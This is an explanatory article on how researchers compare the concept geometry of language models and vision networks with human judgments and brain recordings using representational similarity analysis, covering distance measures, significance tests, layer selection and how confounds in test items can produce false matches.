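# How reliable are claims that AI concept geometry matches human concepts?

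## What it means to compare concepts by their geometry

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into long lists of numbers. Researchers examine these lists to find out how a model handles concepts such as fear, honesty or friendship. A model's "concept geometry" is the arrangement of its concepts according to how similar their lists are. Several groups have reported that related concepts have similar lists, that opposed concepts have dissimilar ones, and that the whole arrangement looks much like the one psychologists find in people.

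Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a typical result in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted a list of numbers for each of 171 emotion words from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked for the direction along which those lists differed most. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people, an emotion's position along that direction correlated at 0.81 with its pleasantness in the human data. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers fall on a rising straight line; 0 means no linear relationship.)

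The correlation is enough to show that the model arranges emotions as people do in a weak sense, that one set of numbers rises with another. People who repeat the claim usually mean something stronger. Whether the stronger versions are true depends on what the numbers are, which human data they are compared with, and how the two can be compared at all.

### From text to a concept vector

A language model consists of layers, each containing thousands of simple units. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), each unit in a layer produces one number, and these numbers, in a fixed order, form the layer's activity vector. Neuroscientists describe brains in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each neuron in a brain region as one dimension of a space, so the region's pattern of activity at a given moment is a point in that space. In a brain or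 a model, a representation is the pattern of activity that encodes an input or a concept.

One activity vector belongs to one token in one text, so it reflects a great deal besides the concept of interest. To isolate a concept, researchers average over many texts and subtract a comparison average:

concept vector for fear = average activity on texts about fear − average activity on comparison texts

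Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. Without the subtraction, the vectors for fear and joy would look nearly alike, because both would mostly reflect what the stories have in common, such as English prose and a character in a scene. The subtraction also makes each concept vector relative to the chosen baseline. Subtracting the average activity on weather reports from the activity on the same fear stories would give a different vector, which would reflect more of what the stories have in common.

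The linear representation hypothesis treats a concept as a direction in a model's activity. According to *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), the hypothesis explains why simple classifiers can detect concepts in that activity and why adding a vector to it can change what the model writes.

### Why researchers compare distances

We can't directly subtract a person's fear vector from a model's. The model's vector has thousands of entries in arbitrary units, while the data from the person may be a single rating of how unpleasant fear is on a nine-point scale. Functional MRI provides more numbers, one for each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), but they measure changes in blood oxygen, and voxel 412 has no particular relation to unit 412 of the model. Comparing two people's brains raises the same difficulty.

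One way to compare the two systems is to fit a translation from one system's dimensions to the other's. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that this is often hard and generally requires separate experimental data. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* mentions that, with enough dimensions, a fitted translation can also show structure that is not there.

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued for comparing the relations among things with the relations among their internal representations, rather than looking for a resemblance between each thing and its own representation. They called a resemblance between the two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism. For example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. A first-order isomorphism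 would require each representation to resemble its own object. Edelman and Shahbazi (2012) object in *Renewing the respect for similarity* that such a resemblance only postpones the problem of making sense of the world.

The same method can compare two minds, or a mind and a machine. For example, four emotions make six pairs. A person could rate how different the two emotions in each pair are, from 1 to 7, and a researcher could compute the distance between the model's vectors for those emotions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The numbers below are invented.

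| Pair | Person's rating of difference | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| fear and sadness | 2 | 0.6 |
| joy and calm | 3 | 0.8 |
| calm and sadness | 4 | 0.9 |
| joy and fear | 5 | 1.3 |
| calm and fear | 6 | 1.4 |
| joy and sadness | 7 | 1.5 |

The two columns share no units, and there is no thousand-dimensional vector for the person. But the six pairs are in the same order in both columns, so the two geometries match in order for these four items. A system's dissimilarity matrix is the full table of distances between every pair of items, and its representational geometry is the arrangement those distances define. The matrix grows quickly with the number of items, from 990 pairs for 45 emotions to 14,535 for 171.

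Distances make this comparison possible because they don't depend on how each system arranges its dimensions. Shuffling the order of a model's units or rotating the whole cloud of points changes the vectors but leaves every straight-line distance the same. Researchers therefore don't need to match units to voxels, but they still need to match items, so that "fear" in one matrix lines up with "fear" in the other.

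### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned this idea into a general method for neuroscience. They were concerned that the field had no common way to relate its three branches: recordings of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. They proposed computing a dissimilarity matrix in each branch and comparing the matrices. To demonstrate the method, they compared computational models, ranging from simple to complex, with functional MRI recordings of people's responses to pictures of objects. The recordings came from the early visual cortex and from a region that responds strongly to faces.

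*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps in representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers first estimate the distance between every pair of items in the brain data. They then compute a matrix of distances for each candidate model and score how well it predicts the brain's matrix, for instance with a correlation coefficient. Finally, they test statistically which candidate predicts best. In neuroscience, then, RSA is a way to compare models. The shorter form, in which researchers correlate one model's matrix with one human matrix and report the result, omits the third step.

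A classifier can detect a concept in a model without showing how the model arranges that concept among others. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a functional MRI study of colour that illustrates this. A computer could identify the colour a person was seeing most accurately from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But the distances between colours in V1 did not match how similar the colours look to people, who see orange as close to red, for example. The distances in V4, a later visual area, did match perceived similarity.

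Language researchers have used RSA on their models since at least 2019. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* applies it to concepts from distant domains and uses Shepard and Chipman's terms to distinguish the two kinds of match. A first-order match would be a direction that two concepts share, and a second-order match is a similarity between two arrangements.

### Three kinds of human reference

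"Human concepts" can mean at least three things in this research, and a model may match one of them without matching the others.

Brain recordings are the most direct counterpart to a model's activity vectors. Researchers show people pictures or words in a scanner and compute the distances between the resulting patterns of brain activity. These distances depend on the brain region, as the colour example shows, so a single brain has many geometries.

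People's judgments are cheaper to collect and far more common. Participants rate how similar two items are, sort them on a screen, or pick the odd one out of three. Their answers depend on which property they compare. Edelman and Shahbazi quote a psychologist's example of an observer who, when told to judge the similarity of two differently coloured weights, ought to ask, "in what respect?" People also disagree with one another, so no model can agree perfectly with all of them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that disagreement. If the ceiling is 0.6, a score of 0.55 is close to the maximum.

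People's similarity judgments only partly match brain activity. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compares the two for the same 96 images, or 4,560 pairs, using a part of the visual system that responds to objects. According to Kriegeskorte and Kievit's summary, both the judgments and the brain activity separate living from lifeless things and faces from bodies. The judgments also separate humans from other animals, and man-made from natural objects, much more than the brain region does. A larger project, *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, correlated a matrix of people's judgments about objects with two kinds of brain recording. The correspondence was closest in areas of the cortex that handle objects, and some was present as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

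The remaining kind of reference is a layout that a psychological theory predicts. For emotions and values, two such layouts dominate.

Many psychologists describe emotions using two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). Joy and contentment are both pleasant, for example, but joy is higher in arousal. Plotted on these two axes, emotion words fall roughly into a circle, which psychologists call the affective circumplex. The axes come from the theory, and researchers use people's ratings to place each word on them. Emotions that differ in other ways can end up close together. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, although fear typically goes with retreat and anger with attack.

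The Schwartz value circle serves a similar purpose for values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values and that these form a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, and back to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, while opposite values conflict, so pursuing power tends to get in the way of universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). A researcher can derive a dissimilarity matrix from the circle without asking any participants. If the ten values are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, which simplifies the theory, the distance between two values k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/10), or about 0.62 for neighbours and 2 for opposites.

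### Four claims that reports run together

The claim that a model's concepts match human concepts can mean any of four things, which differ in kind rather than in strength. For example, a model's concept of fear could guide its output much as fear guides a person, even if the model arranged the other emotions quite differently from the way people do.

1. **The two matrices correlate.** Pairs of items that lie far apart in the model also tend to lie far apart in the human reference. This is a claim about two tables of numbers, for the items that the researchers chose.

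2. **The same features produce both matrices.** People place joy far from grief because one is pleasant and the other is not, and the model's vectors lie far apart for that reason too. The rival explanation is a confound, a feature that varies along with the one of interest and can produce the same result. Stories about joy may contain more weddings and stories about grief more hospitals, for example, and the distance in the model could come from the settings. Whether the data could single out the true explanation among its rivals is a question of identifiability. Researchers can check this with model recovery: they simulate data from an explanation they know to be true and see whether their analysis picks it out. Another check is a lexical baseline, which repeats the analysis on word counts, or on a model's static word vectors (one fixed list of numbers per word, whatever the sentence),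 and so leaves out the model's own processing.

3. **The concept does the same work in behaviour.** In people, representations have consequences for what they can do. Kriegeskorte and Kievit report a study of English and Japanese speakers in which the distance between the sounds "la" and "ra" in the auditory cortex predicted how well a listener could tell them apart. The corresponding claim about a model is that its representation of fear changes its output in the ways that fear changes what people do. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a concept vector to the model's activity while it runs and watching what happens to its behaviour.

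4. **The system holds the value or has the emotion.** This is a claim about the model itself: that it cares about honesty, say, or feels afraid. It goes beyond having a representation of fear, which a novelist needs in order to write a frightened character and can use while perfectly calm. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on the model's emotion representations, and they add that these do not imply any subjective experience.

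## How a similarity score is calculated and what its size means

In the invented table of four emotions, you can easily see that the six pairs come in the same order for the person and the model. With dozens of emotions there are too many pairs to check by eye, so researchers condense the comparison into a single score. They choose the items, extract a vector for each one, usually centre the vectors, choose a distance, build the two matrices, correlate them and test the result for significance. Researchers with the same data can choose differently at most of these steps and get very different scores.

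### Items and vectors

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) compares language models with brain recordings on 180 concepts. The researchers presented each concept in sentences, pictures and word clouds, then averaged the results into one vector per concept for each model layer and each brain region. The 180 concepts make 16,110 pairs, which all have the same weight in the final score, so the choice of concepts largely determines what the score measures. If the list contained only unpleasant emotions, for example, the score could not show whether a model separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

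An average over texts is only an estimate, and errors in the estimates push distances up. If two concepts had identical true vectors, averages over different stories would still differ a little, so the distance between them would come out above zero. Schütt and colleagues warn that this bias can give a matrix a structure that comes from the experiment rather than from the representations, because some items are noisier than others. Their remedy is to split the data into independent halves and multiply the difference found in one half by the difference found in the other:

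d(a, b) = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two estimates of the vector for concept a, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they cancel on average. Schütt and colleagues developed their methods for brain recordings, but a researcher could split a model's stories in the same way.

### Centring builds in opposition

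Researchers often compare concept vectors by their cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of the vectors:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Subtracting the vectors' overall average (centring them), as Sofroniew and colleagues did, can greatly change their cosine similarities.

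For example, suppose a system places four emotions by valence and arousal: happy at (2, 1), calm at (2, −1), angry at (−2, 1) and sad at (−2, −1). Each vector also has a third entry of 10, which reflects what all the stories have in common. The cosine is then 0.98 between happy and calm, 0.92 between happy and angry, and 0.90 between happy and sad. Centring removes the third entry, and the cosines become 0.6, −0.6 and −1. Happy and sad go from nearly parallel to exactly opposite, although the system is the same.

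Some opposition of this kind is guaranteed. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If there are n vectors, all of length L, expanding that square gives

0 = nL² + L² × (sum of the cosines over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs)

and the average cosine between two different items is therefore exactly −1/(n − 1). For the four emotions it is −1/3. For three items of equal length, every pair has a cosine of exactly −0.5, so centred vectors for joy, pride and contentment would point away from one another even though all three emotions are pleasant. Real vectors differ in length, and then the exact formula no longer holds, but some pairs must still have negative cosines unless all the centred vectors are at right angles or zero, which the sum rules out for any set that varies at all.

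The guaranteed average cosine gets closer to zero as the list grows, from −0.11 for ten values to −0.006 for 171 emotions. In a long list, a strongly negative cosine between two particular emotions is therefore informative, though the mere presence of negative cosines is not. In a short list, even large negative cosines may result from the arithmetic alone.

### What each distance ignores

Researchers usually turn the cosine into a distance by subtracting it from 1. The main alternative is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between matching entries:

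d²(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² = |x|² + |y|² − 2 x · y

Cosine distance does not depend on vector length. If a model's vectors for "annoyed" and "furious" pointed the same way but the second were three times as long, their cosine distance would be zero, while their squared Euclidean distance would reflect the difference in intensity. Centring the vectors does not change squared Euclidean distance, which does not depend on where the zero point is. When all vectors have the same length L, the two distances differ only by a constant factor, because d² = 2L²(1 − cos).

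A third common choice is correlation distance, which the study of 180 concepts used. It equals cosine distance after each vector's average is subtracted from its entries, so it is also unaffected by a uniform rise or fall in activity across all the units.

Few studies test which distance measure suits the system being studied. *Measures of Neural Similarity* did this for brain data. The researchers trained a classifier to identify items from brain activity and checked which measure best predicted its mistakes, because similar items should be easier to confuse. They note that neuroscientists have often assumed that correlation is the right measure.

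### From two matrices to one number

A dissimilarity matrix contains each pair twice and has zeros on its diagonal, where each item meets itself. Researchers keep one copy of each pair, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 numbers per system. The usual score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

r = Σ (aₚ − ā)(bₚ − b̄) / √[Σ (aₚ − ā)² × Σ (bₚ − b̄)²]

Here aₚ and bₚ are the two systems' distances for pair p, ā and b̄ are the average distances, and the sums run over all pairs. Multiplying every entry in either matrix by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every entry, doesn't change the result. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the distances, so it depends only on the order of the pairs by distance.

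A high score can hide a large gap. Take the four emotions again, with people placing them at valence ±2 and arousal ±1, and a model that encodes valence alone. The squared distances are:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| happy and calm | 4 | 0 |
| angry and sad | 4 | 0 |
| happy and angry | 16 | 16 |
| calm and sad | 16 | 16 |
| happy and sad | 20 | 16 |
| calm and angry | 20 | 16 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, even though the model lacks one of the two dimensions and so does not distinguish happy from calm, or angry from sad.

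The score is high because squared distances add up across dimensions. In the human data, a difference in valence adds 16 to a pair's squared distance and a difference in arousal adds only 4, so valence accounts for most of the variation among the pairs. If people instead placed the emotions at valence ±1, each dimension would add 4, the human column would become 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, and the correlation with the same model would drop to 0.50.

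The model has the same defect in both cases. The score measures how well the model predicts the variation among these particular distances, and one dimension with a wide spread can account for nearly all of that variation. A score of 0.97 therefore does not mean that the model captures 97 per cent of what people distinguish.

### Pairs are not independent observations

A correlation of 0.97 over six pairs has a p-value of about 0.001 in a standard test that treats the pairs as independent observations. Under that assumption, unrelated data would produce a correlation this strong about once in a thousand tries.

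But the pairs are not independent. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, and each item appears in 19 of them. If the vector for fear is inaccurate, all 19 of its distances are too. In a standard test at the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation is significant above about 0.14 with 190 independent observations, but only above about 0.44 with 20.

A permutation test avoids the assumption. Researchers keep one matrix as it is and shuffle the item labels of the other, so that the row and column for fear might now line up with those for pride. They recompute the score and repeat the procedure many times. Shuffling whole items, rather than the 190 separate distances, preserves the dependence among pairs that share an item. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the p-value as

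p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

where K is the number of shuffles. They used 200, for which the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005.

Four emotions allow only 24 orderings of the labels, so the test can try them all. Eight of the 24 keep happy paired with calm and angry with sad, and each of these gives the same 0.97. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or one in three, so the result is unremarkable, although it seemed to have odds of a thousand to one against chance.

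A significant permutation test is evidence only that the two matrices have some relationship. Schütt and colleagues point out that matrices tend to correlate positively even for very different representations, because physically very similar items tend to be close in all of them. They call treating a significant score as evidence for a particular model the "single-model-significance fallacy". A fairer test compares the model's score with the scores of rival models and with the noise ceiling.

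The shuffling can also be stricter. Gröger and colleagues note that ordinary shuffling assumes all items are interchangeable, and that items in groups require shuffles that respect the groups. For example, shuffling only within the pleasant emotions and within the unpleasant ones preserves the division by valence. The valence-only model then scores 0.97 in every shuffle, so the p-value is 1 and the test gives no evidence that the model matches people on anything beyond valence.

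### Choosing the best layer

A large model may have dozens of layers, and each gives its own matrix. In the study of 180 concepts, the researchers repeated the comparison for every layer and several ways of combining tokens, and reported each model's best result. The best of many scores is higher than a typical one even when no real match exists. If each of 60 layers had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a significance test by luck, at least one would pass about 95 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the best score is inflated less than if they were independent, but Gröger and colleagues show that the inflation still grows with the number of layers.

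One good remedy is to pick each model's best layer on one set of pictures and report that layer's score on another, as *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) does. Another is to include the search for the best layer in the permutation test, as Gröger and colleagues do. They apply each shuffle to every layer, record the best score from each shuffle, and compare the real best score with those.

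### Generalising to new items and new people

A permutation test covers only the items tested, but most claims about concept geometry are broader. A researcher who tests 45 emotions wants to draw conclusions about emotions in general and about people who did not take part.

Schütt and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate how much a score would vary with new items. For a list of 45 emotions, the computer draws 45 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the score. Researchers must leave out the distance between an emotion and its duplicate, since it is zero in both systems and would raise the score. The spread of scores over many draws indicates how much the result depends on which emotions were included.

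Researchers can resample people in the same way, but resampling people and items together counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three estimates of the variance (a measure of spread):

corrected variance = 2 × (variance over people + variance over items) − variance over both

In their simulations the corrected figure was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 items.

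They also simulated what happens when researchers resample only people. They built two models that predicted the data equally well over 1,000 items, then simulated experiments on smaller samples of those items. Tests that ignored the choice of items wrongly favoured one model in up to 60 per cent of cases, against the intended 5 per cent. The error rate rose with the number of people, because one model has a slight advantage by chance in any small sample of items, and adding people makes that advantage more likely to be statistically significant.

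Some claims don't need this kind of generalisation. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of how the brain represents finger movements, which covered all five fingers and so had no others to generalise to. The same is true of a comparison of the ten values on Schwartz's circle, if the claim concerns only those ten. But a list of 45 emotion words is a sample from a much larger vocabulary, so a claim about emotion words in general does need it.

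### How far the conclusion depends on the measure

Correlating two lists of distances is only one way to compare geometries. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an essay by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, mentions a review that found well over 30 measures in use. A popular one among AI researchers is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tables of dot products instead of distances. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that CKA is RSA under another name, given two choices. The distances must be squared Euclidean, and the researcher must centre each whole matrix so that its rows and columns sum to zero. The score is then the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

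S(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

Without the centring, this score is too high because distances are never negative. Williams shows that three points in a plane cannot score below 1/3. For example, suppose A, B and C are evenly spaced on a line in one system, while in the other A and C coincide and B lies apart. The squared distances for AB, BC and AC are 1, 1 and 4 in the first system, and 1, 1 and 0 in the second. These distances give a matrix cosine of 1/3, a CKA of 0 and a Pearson correlation of −1.

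The four emotions give a similar spread. The table compares people with the valence-only model on six measures, for both versions of the human data.

| Measure | Human valence ±2 | Human valence ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of squared distances | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation, ties broken at random | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Matrix cosine without centring | 0.98 | 0.87 |
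| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Share of items with the same nearest neighbour | 1.00 | undefined (ties) |

The two Spearman rows differ because the model gives several pairs exactly the same distance. Schütt and colleagues advise against the standard version in such cases, since it favours matrices with ties.

Real data show the same dependence, although most of the evidence comes from vision models rather than language models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain recordings from ten people who watched short videos. Under linear predictivity, which fits a linear mapping from the model's activity to the brain's, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did in almost every region. RSA on the same recordings gave no sign that the models had reached the limit set by other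 people's brains.

The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. In earlier work, networks that classified images more accurately were also more similar to the brain, up to a point. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used a measure based only on the information needed to tell two categories apart, such as boats and cars. For each network and brain, they found the direction that best separates the categories, then compared systems by correlating the positions of individual images along those directions. Across 43 networks, the more accurate ones were less similar to monkeys' brains, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. The average similarity between a network and the monkeys was 0.29, compared with 0.57 between the two monkeys.

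Gröger and colleagues found that evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis depends partly on the measure used. According to the hypothesis, as networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. The researchers compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected each similarity score for what shuffled data would produce. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are.

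Uncorrected CKA rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, it can approach 1 as dimensions are added, even if the two representations have only a slight real similarity. This matters for concept research because a study may test only a few dozen concepts on a model with thousands of units. Pearson and Spearman correlations between distances do not have this baseline problem, because they average exactly zero over all possible shuffles of the items.

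In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 scores of similarity to humans or other primates. The average correlation between the scores was only 0.198. The scores came from different datasets as well as different formulas, so differences in formula don't explain all of the disagreement.

One way to choose a similarity measure is to check it against behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) did this for 19 vision models. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, agreed best with how similarly the models classified images. Linear predictivity agreed only moderately, and on one task it did not visibly separate trained networks from untrained ones. However, the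 best measure for predicting image classification may not be the best for emotions or values, and this method requires first deciding which behaviour matters.

Williams recommends in The Transmitter reporting several measures, because each captures a different aspect of the representations. This would expose results that depend on one formula, but it would not catch every error. In the four-emotion example with valence at ±2, five of the six measures give 0.87 or more to a model that ignores arousal.

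## How the choice of test items can produce a false match

Two systems can get a high similarity score while using entirely different features, if those features vary together across the test items. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) imagine one system that represents objects by how shiny they are and another that uses their overall shape. A balloon and a light bulb are both shiny and round, while a dog is neither. Both systems therefore place the balloon near the light bulb and the dog far from both, and their dissimilarity matrices match.

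The group calls this the mimic effect, in which two systems that use different features, or process them very differently, end up with similar geometries. In the modulation effect, the same two systems get a different score when the test items change. If a toaster replaced the balloon, the first system would still place it near the light bulb because both are shiny, but the second would not, so the score would drop.

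Shininess and shape are second-order confounds here. A second-order confound has to differ between categories, as an ordinary confound does, and also put the categories at roughly the right distances from one another. You might expect that to happen rarely, so the group ran four studies to find out how easily it can happen.

### Two formulas that agree on only one dataset

The first study used no brains or networks, only points on a plane and two formulas for how similar two points are:

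k₁(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

k₂(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|)

The first depends on the distance between the points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. The second is cosine similarity, which depends only on the points' directions from the origin.

Each dataset had two clusters of 50 points. One dataset stood for birds and bicycles, with clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The other stood for dogs and aeroplanes, with clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are 9.9 apart in both datasets, so the first formula separates the clusters in each. But the cosine between the centres is 0.25 in the first dataset and 1 in the second, where both centres lie on the same line from the origin. The two similarity matrices correlated strongly on birds and bicycles and weakly on dogs and aeroplanes. Since the formulas stayed the same, the difference must come from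 the choice of items.

### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues had chosen those formulas and points to produce the effect. Their second study used photographs and VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network. They trained the network to sort photographs into ten categories, such as cats, dogs and ships, and measured the distances between its internal representations of the categories. Then they changed one pixel in every photograph, and the position of that pixel revealed the category.

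In the main condition, the researchers used a computer search to find ten pixel positions, one for each category, whose distances from each other correlated above 0.90 with the normal network's distances between categories. For example, if the network placed cats near dogs and far from ships, the cat pixel would tend to be near the dog pixel and far from the ship pixel. In two comparison conditions, the pixel distances were either unrelated to the network's distances or negatively correlated with them. The researchers trained new networks on each set of altered photographs.

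The researchers tested every network on photographs with and without the pixel to check which features it used. The normal network was equally accurate on both. The pixel networks classified every photograph correctly when the pixel was there but were close to chance when it was missing, so they had learned almost nothing else that helped them sort photographs.

Even so, on photographs with the pixel, networks from the main condition scored near the noise ceiling, meaning they matched the normal network about as well as a second normal network did. Networks from the other two conditions scored much lower, and without the pixel all three kinds scored low. These comparisons rule out the explanation that all the networks had developed similar features and differed only in the final step that picks a category, because then the position of the pixels would not have mattered.

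The pixel networks started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs, so some features learned from those photographs could still have survived the new training. In the remaining two studies, the researchers instead started the confounded networks from random weights.

### Matching monkey and human brains

The third study compared networks with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers added a white patch of five by five pixels to the images, because networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. They placed the patch so that its positions reproduced the distances between categories in the monkeys' brain activity.

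Networks that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' brains as well as normally trained networks did. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), reports a p-value of 0.38 for the difference between the two kinds of network. A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal, especially here, where eight categories gave each matrix only 28 pairs. But the researchers also compared all 3,200 images individually, which gave about 5.1 million pairs, and in that comparison the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones. As before, the score fell when the patch positions did not follow the monkeys' geometry and when the patch was missing.

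In both of these studies, the researchers deliberately copied the target's geometry into the confound. Their results show that a confound can mimic the target, but the pixels in natural images aren't usually arranged to match the geometry of a monkey's cortex. The fourth study is therefore more important. It used 92 test images that other researchers had shown to people and monkeys, in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. These categories form a hierarchy, with the division between living and lifeless things at the top.

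This time the researchers placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy and not the brain data. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to pixels for lifeless things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to pixels for bodies. Networks trained with five such layouts matched recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex about as well as normal networks did (p = 0.65 for the difference). Networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

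A confound can therefore produce a false match by following the same hierarchy as the brain's distances, without copying them in detail. Many visual features probably follow that hierarchy. For example, cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship.

The group concedes that this does not show that such confounds produced any published result. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found a confound in real data, using the same monkey recordings. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the monkeys' brain activity from a network's activity, then tested it on 168 pairs of images that showed the same object from the same angle on different backgrounds. When they gave the network a different background from the one the monkey saw, prediction accuracy fell by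 more than half. The benchmark this test is based on is meant to measure object recognition, but much of the score came from the backgrounds.

That experiment tested linear prediction rather than RSA. For RSA, the evidence from real brains mainly shows the modulation effect. *Some pitfalls* mentions findings in which the correlation between networks and the human visual cortex ranged from nothing to nearly the noise ceiling, depending on the images.

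### Why emotions and values are vulnerable

Emotion words also have a simple hierarchy, with pleasant and unpleasant at the top. Many features of the stories, from their settings to their endings, could differ between the pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A model that tracked any of these features would separate the two groups.

How high a score could the division alone produce? Suppose it accounts for a share v₁ of the variance in people's distances and a share v₂ in the model's, and that everything else in the two matrices is unrelated. The correlation is then

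r = √(v₁ × v₂)

With shares of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.69. The score would be the same whether the model separated the groups by how the emotions feel or by how the stories end.

Lists that mix virtues with vices, such as honesty, kindness, greed and cruelty, have the same problem. Schwartz's ten values have less of it, because people generally approve of all ten, but the topics of the texts could also produce a false match. Texts about power and achievement may mention companies and money, while texts about benevolence and universalism may mention families and nature. A model that separated texts by topic would then place power far from universalism, as Schwartz's theory does.

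Comparing pairs only within the pleasant group and within the unpleasant group removes the top level of the hierarchy, the split between the two groups. A confound can still follow the lower levels, as pixels did for faces and bodies. For example, fear and anxiety may share settings, such as dark streets and hospital waiting rooms, that anger and annoyance do not. *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* distinguishes graded structure, in which similarity varies continuously, from a division into discrete categories. A high score within each group is better evidence of graded structure than a high overall score, but it does not identify the feature responsible.

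### The reply that geometry was never about mechanism

One answer to the critique is that it disputes a claim that is not part of RSA. Schütt and colleagues describe the distance matrix as a summary that leaves out what individual neurons do but captures the information that a linear readout (any later stage that takes a weighted sum of the activity) could extract. On this view, a network that relies on pixels and a normal network with the same geometry do have something in common, because the same distinctions are equally easy to read from both.

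This is a fair description of the method, and the limitation was already known. *Some pitfalls* quotes an earlier warning by the neuroscientist James Haxby and colleagues that RSA cannot show whether two people's brains are tuned to the same features. But researchers have often drawn stronger conclusions than the method supports. One study that the critics quote took matching matrices as strong evidence about how visual representations arise. Kriegeskorte, one of RSA's inventors, has written that image networks learn representations "highly similar" to those in primate cortex.

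The critics and developers of representational similarity analysis (RSA) now seem to disagree less than they first appeared to. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues suggested in *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (May 2022) that RSA might be an unreliable measure of how similarly two systems represent the world. A year later, they wrote that their results were "not an indictment of RSA per se", only of the inferences people draw from it. A workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), makes the same narrower criticism, arguing that second-order confounds probably exist in current image datasets and calling for experiments that remove them.

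The reply makes it harder to claim that a model's emotions resemble people's. If geometry doesn't identify features, a high score cannot show that pleasantness separates joy from grief in the model. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, likewise argues that RSA does not determine the mechanism.

The reply also doesn't address the modulation effect. A researcher who cares only about geometry still has to say which items it holds for, because the pixel networks had a nearly normal geometry on photographs with the pixel and a very different one on the same photographs without it.

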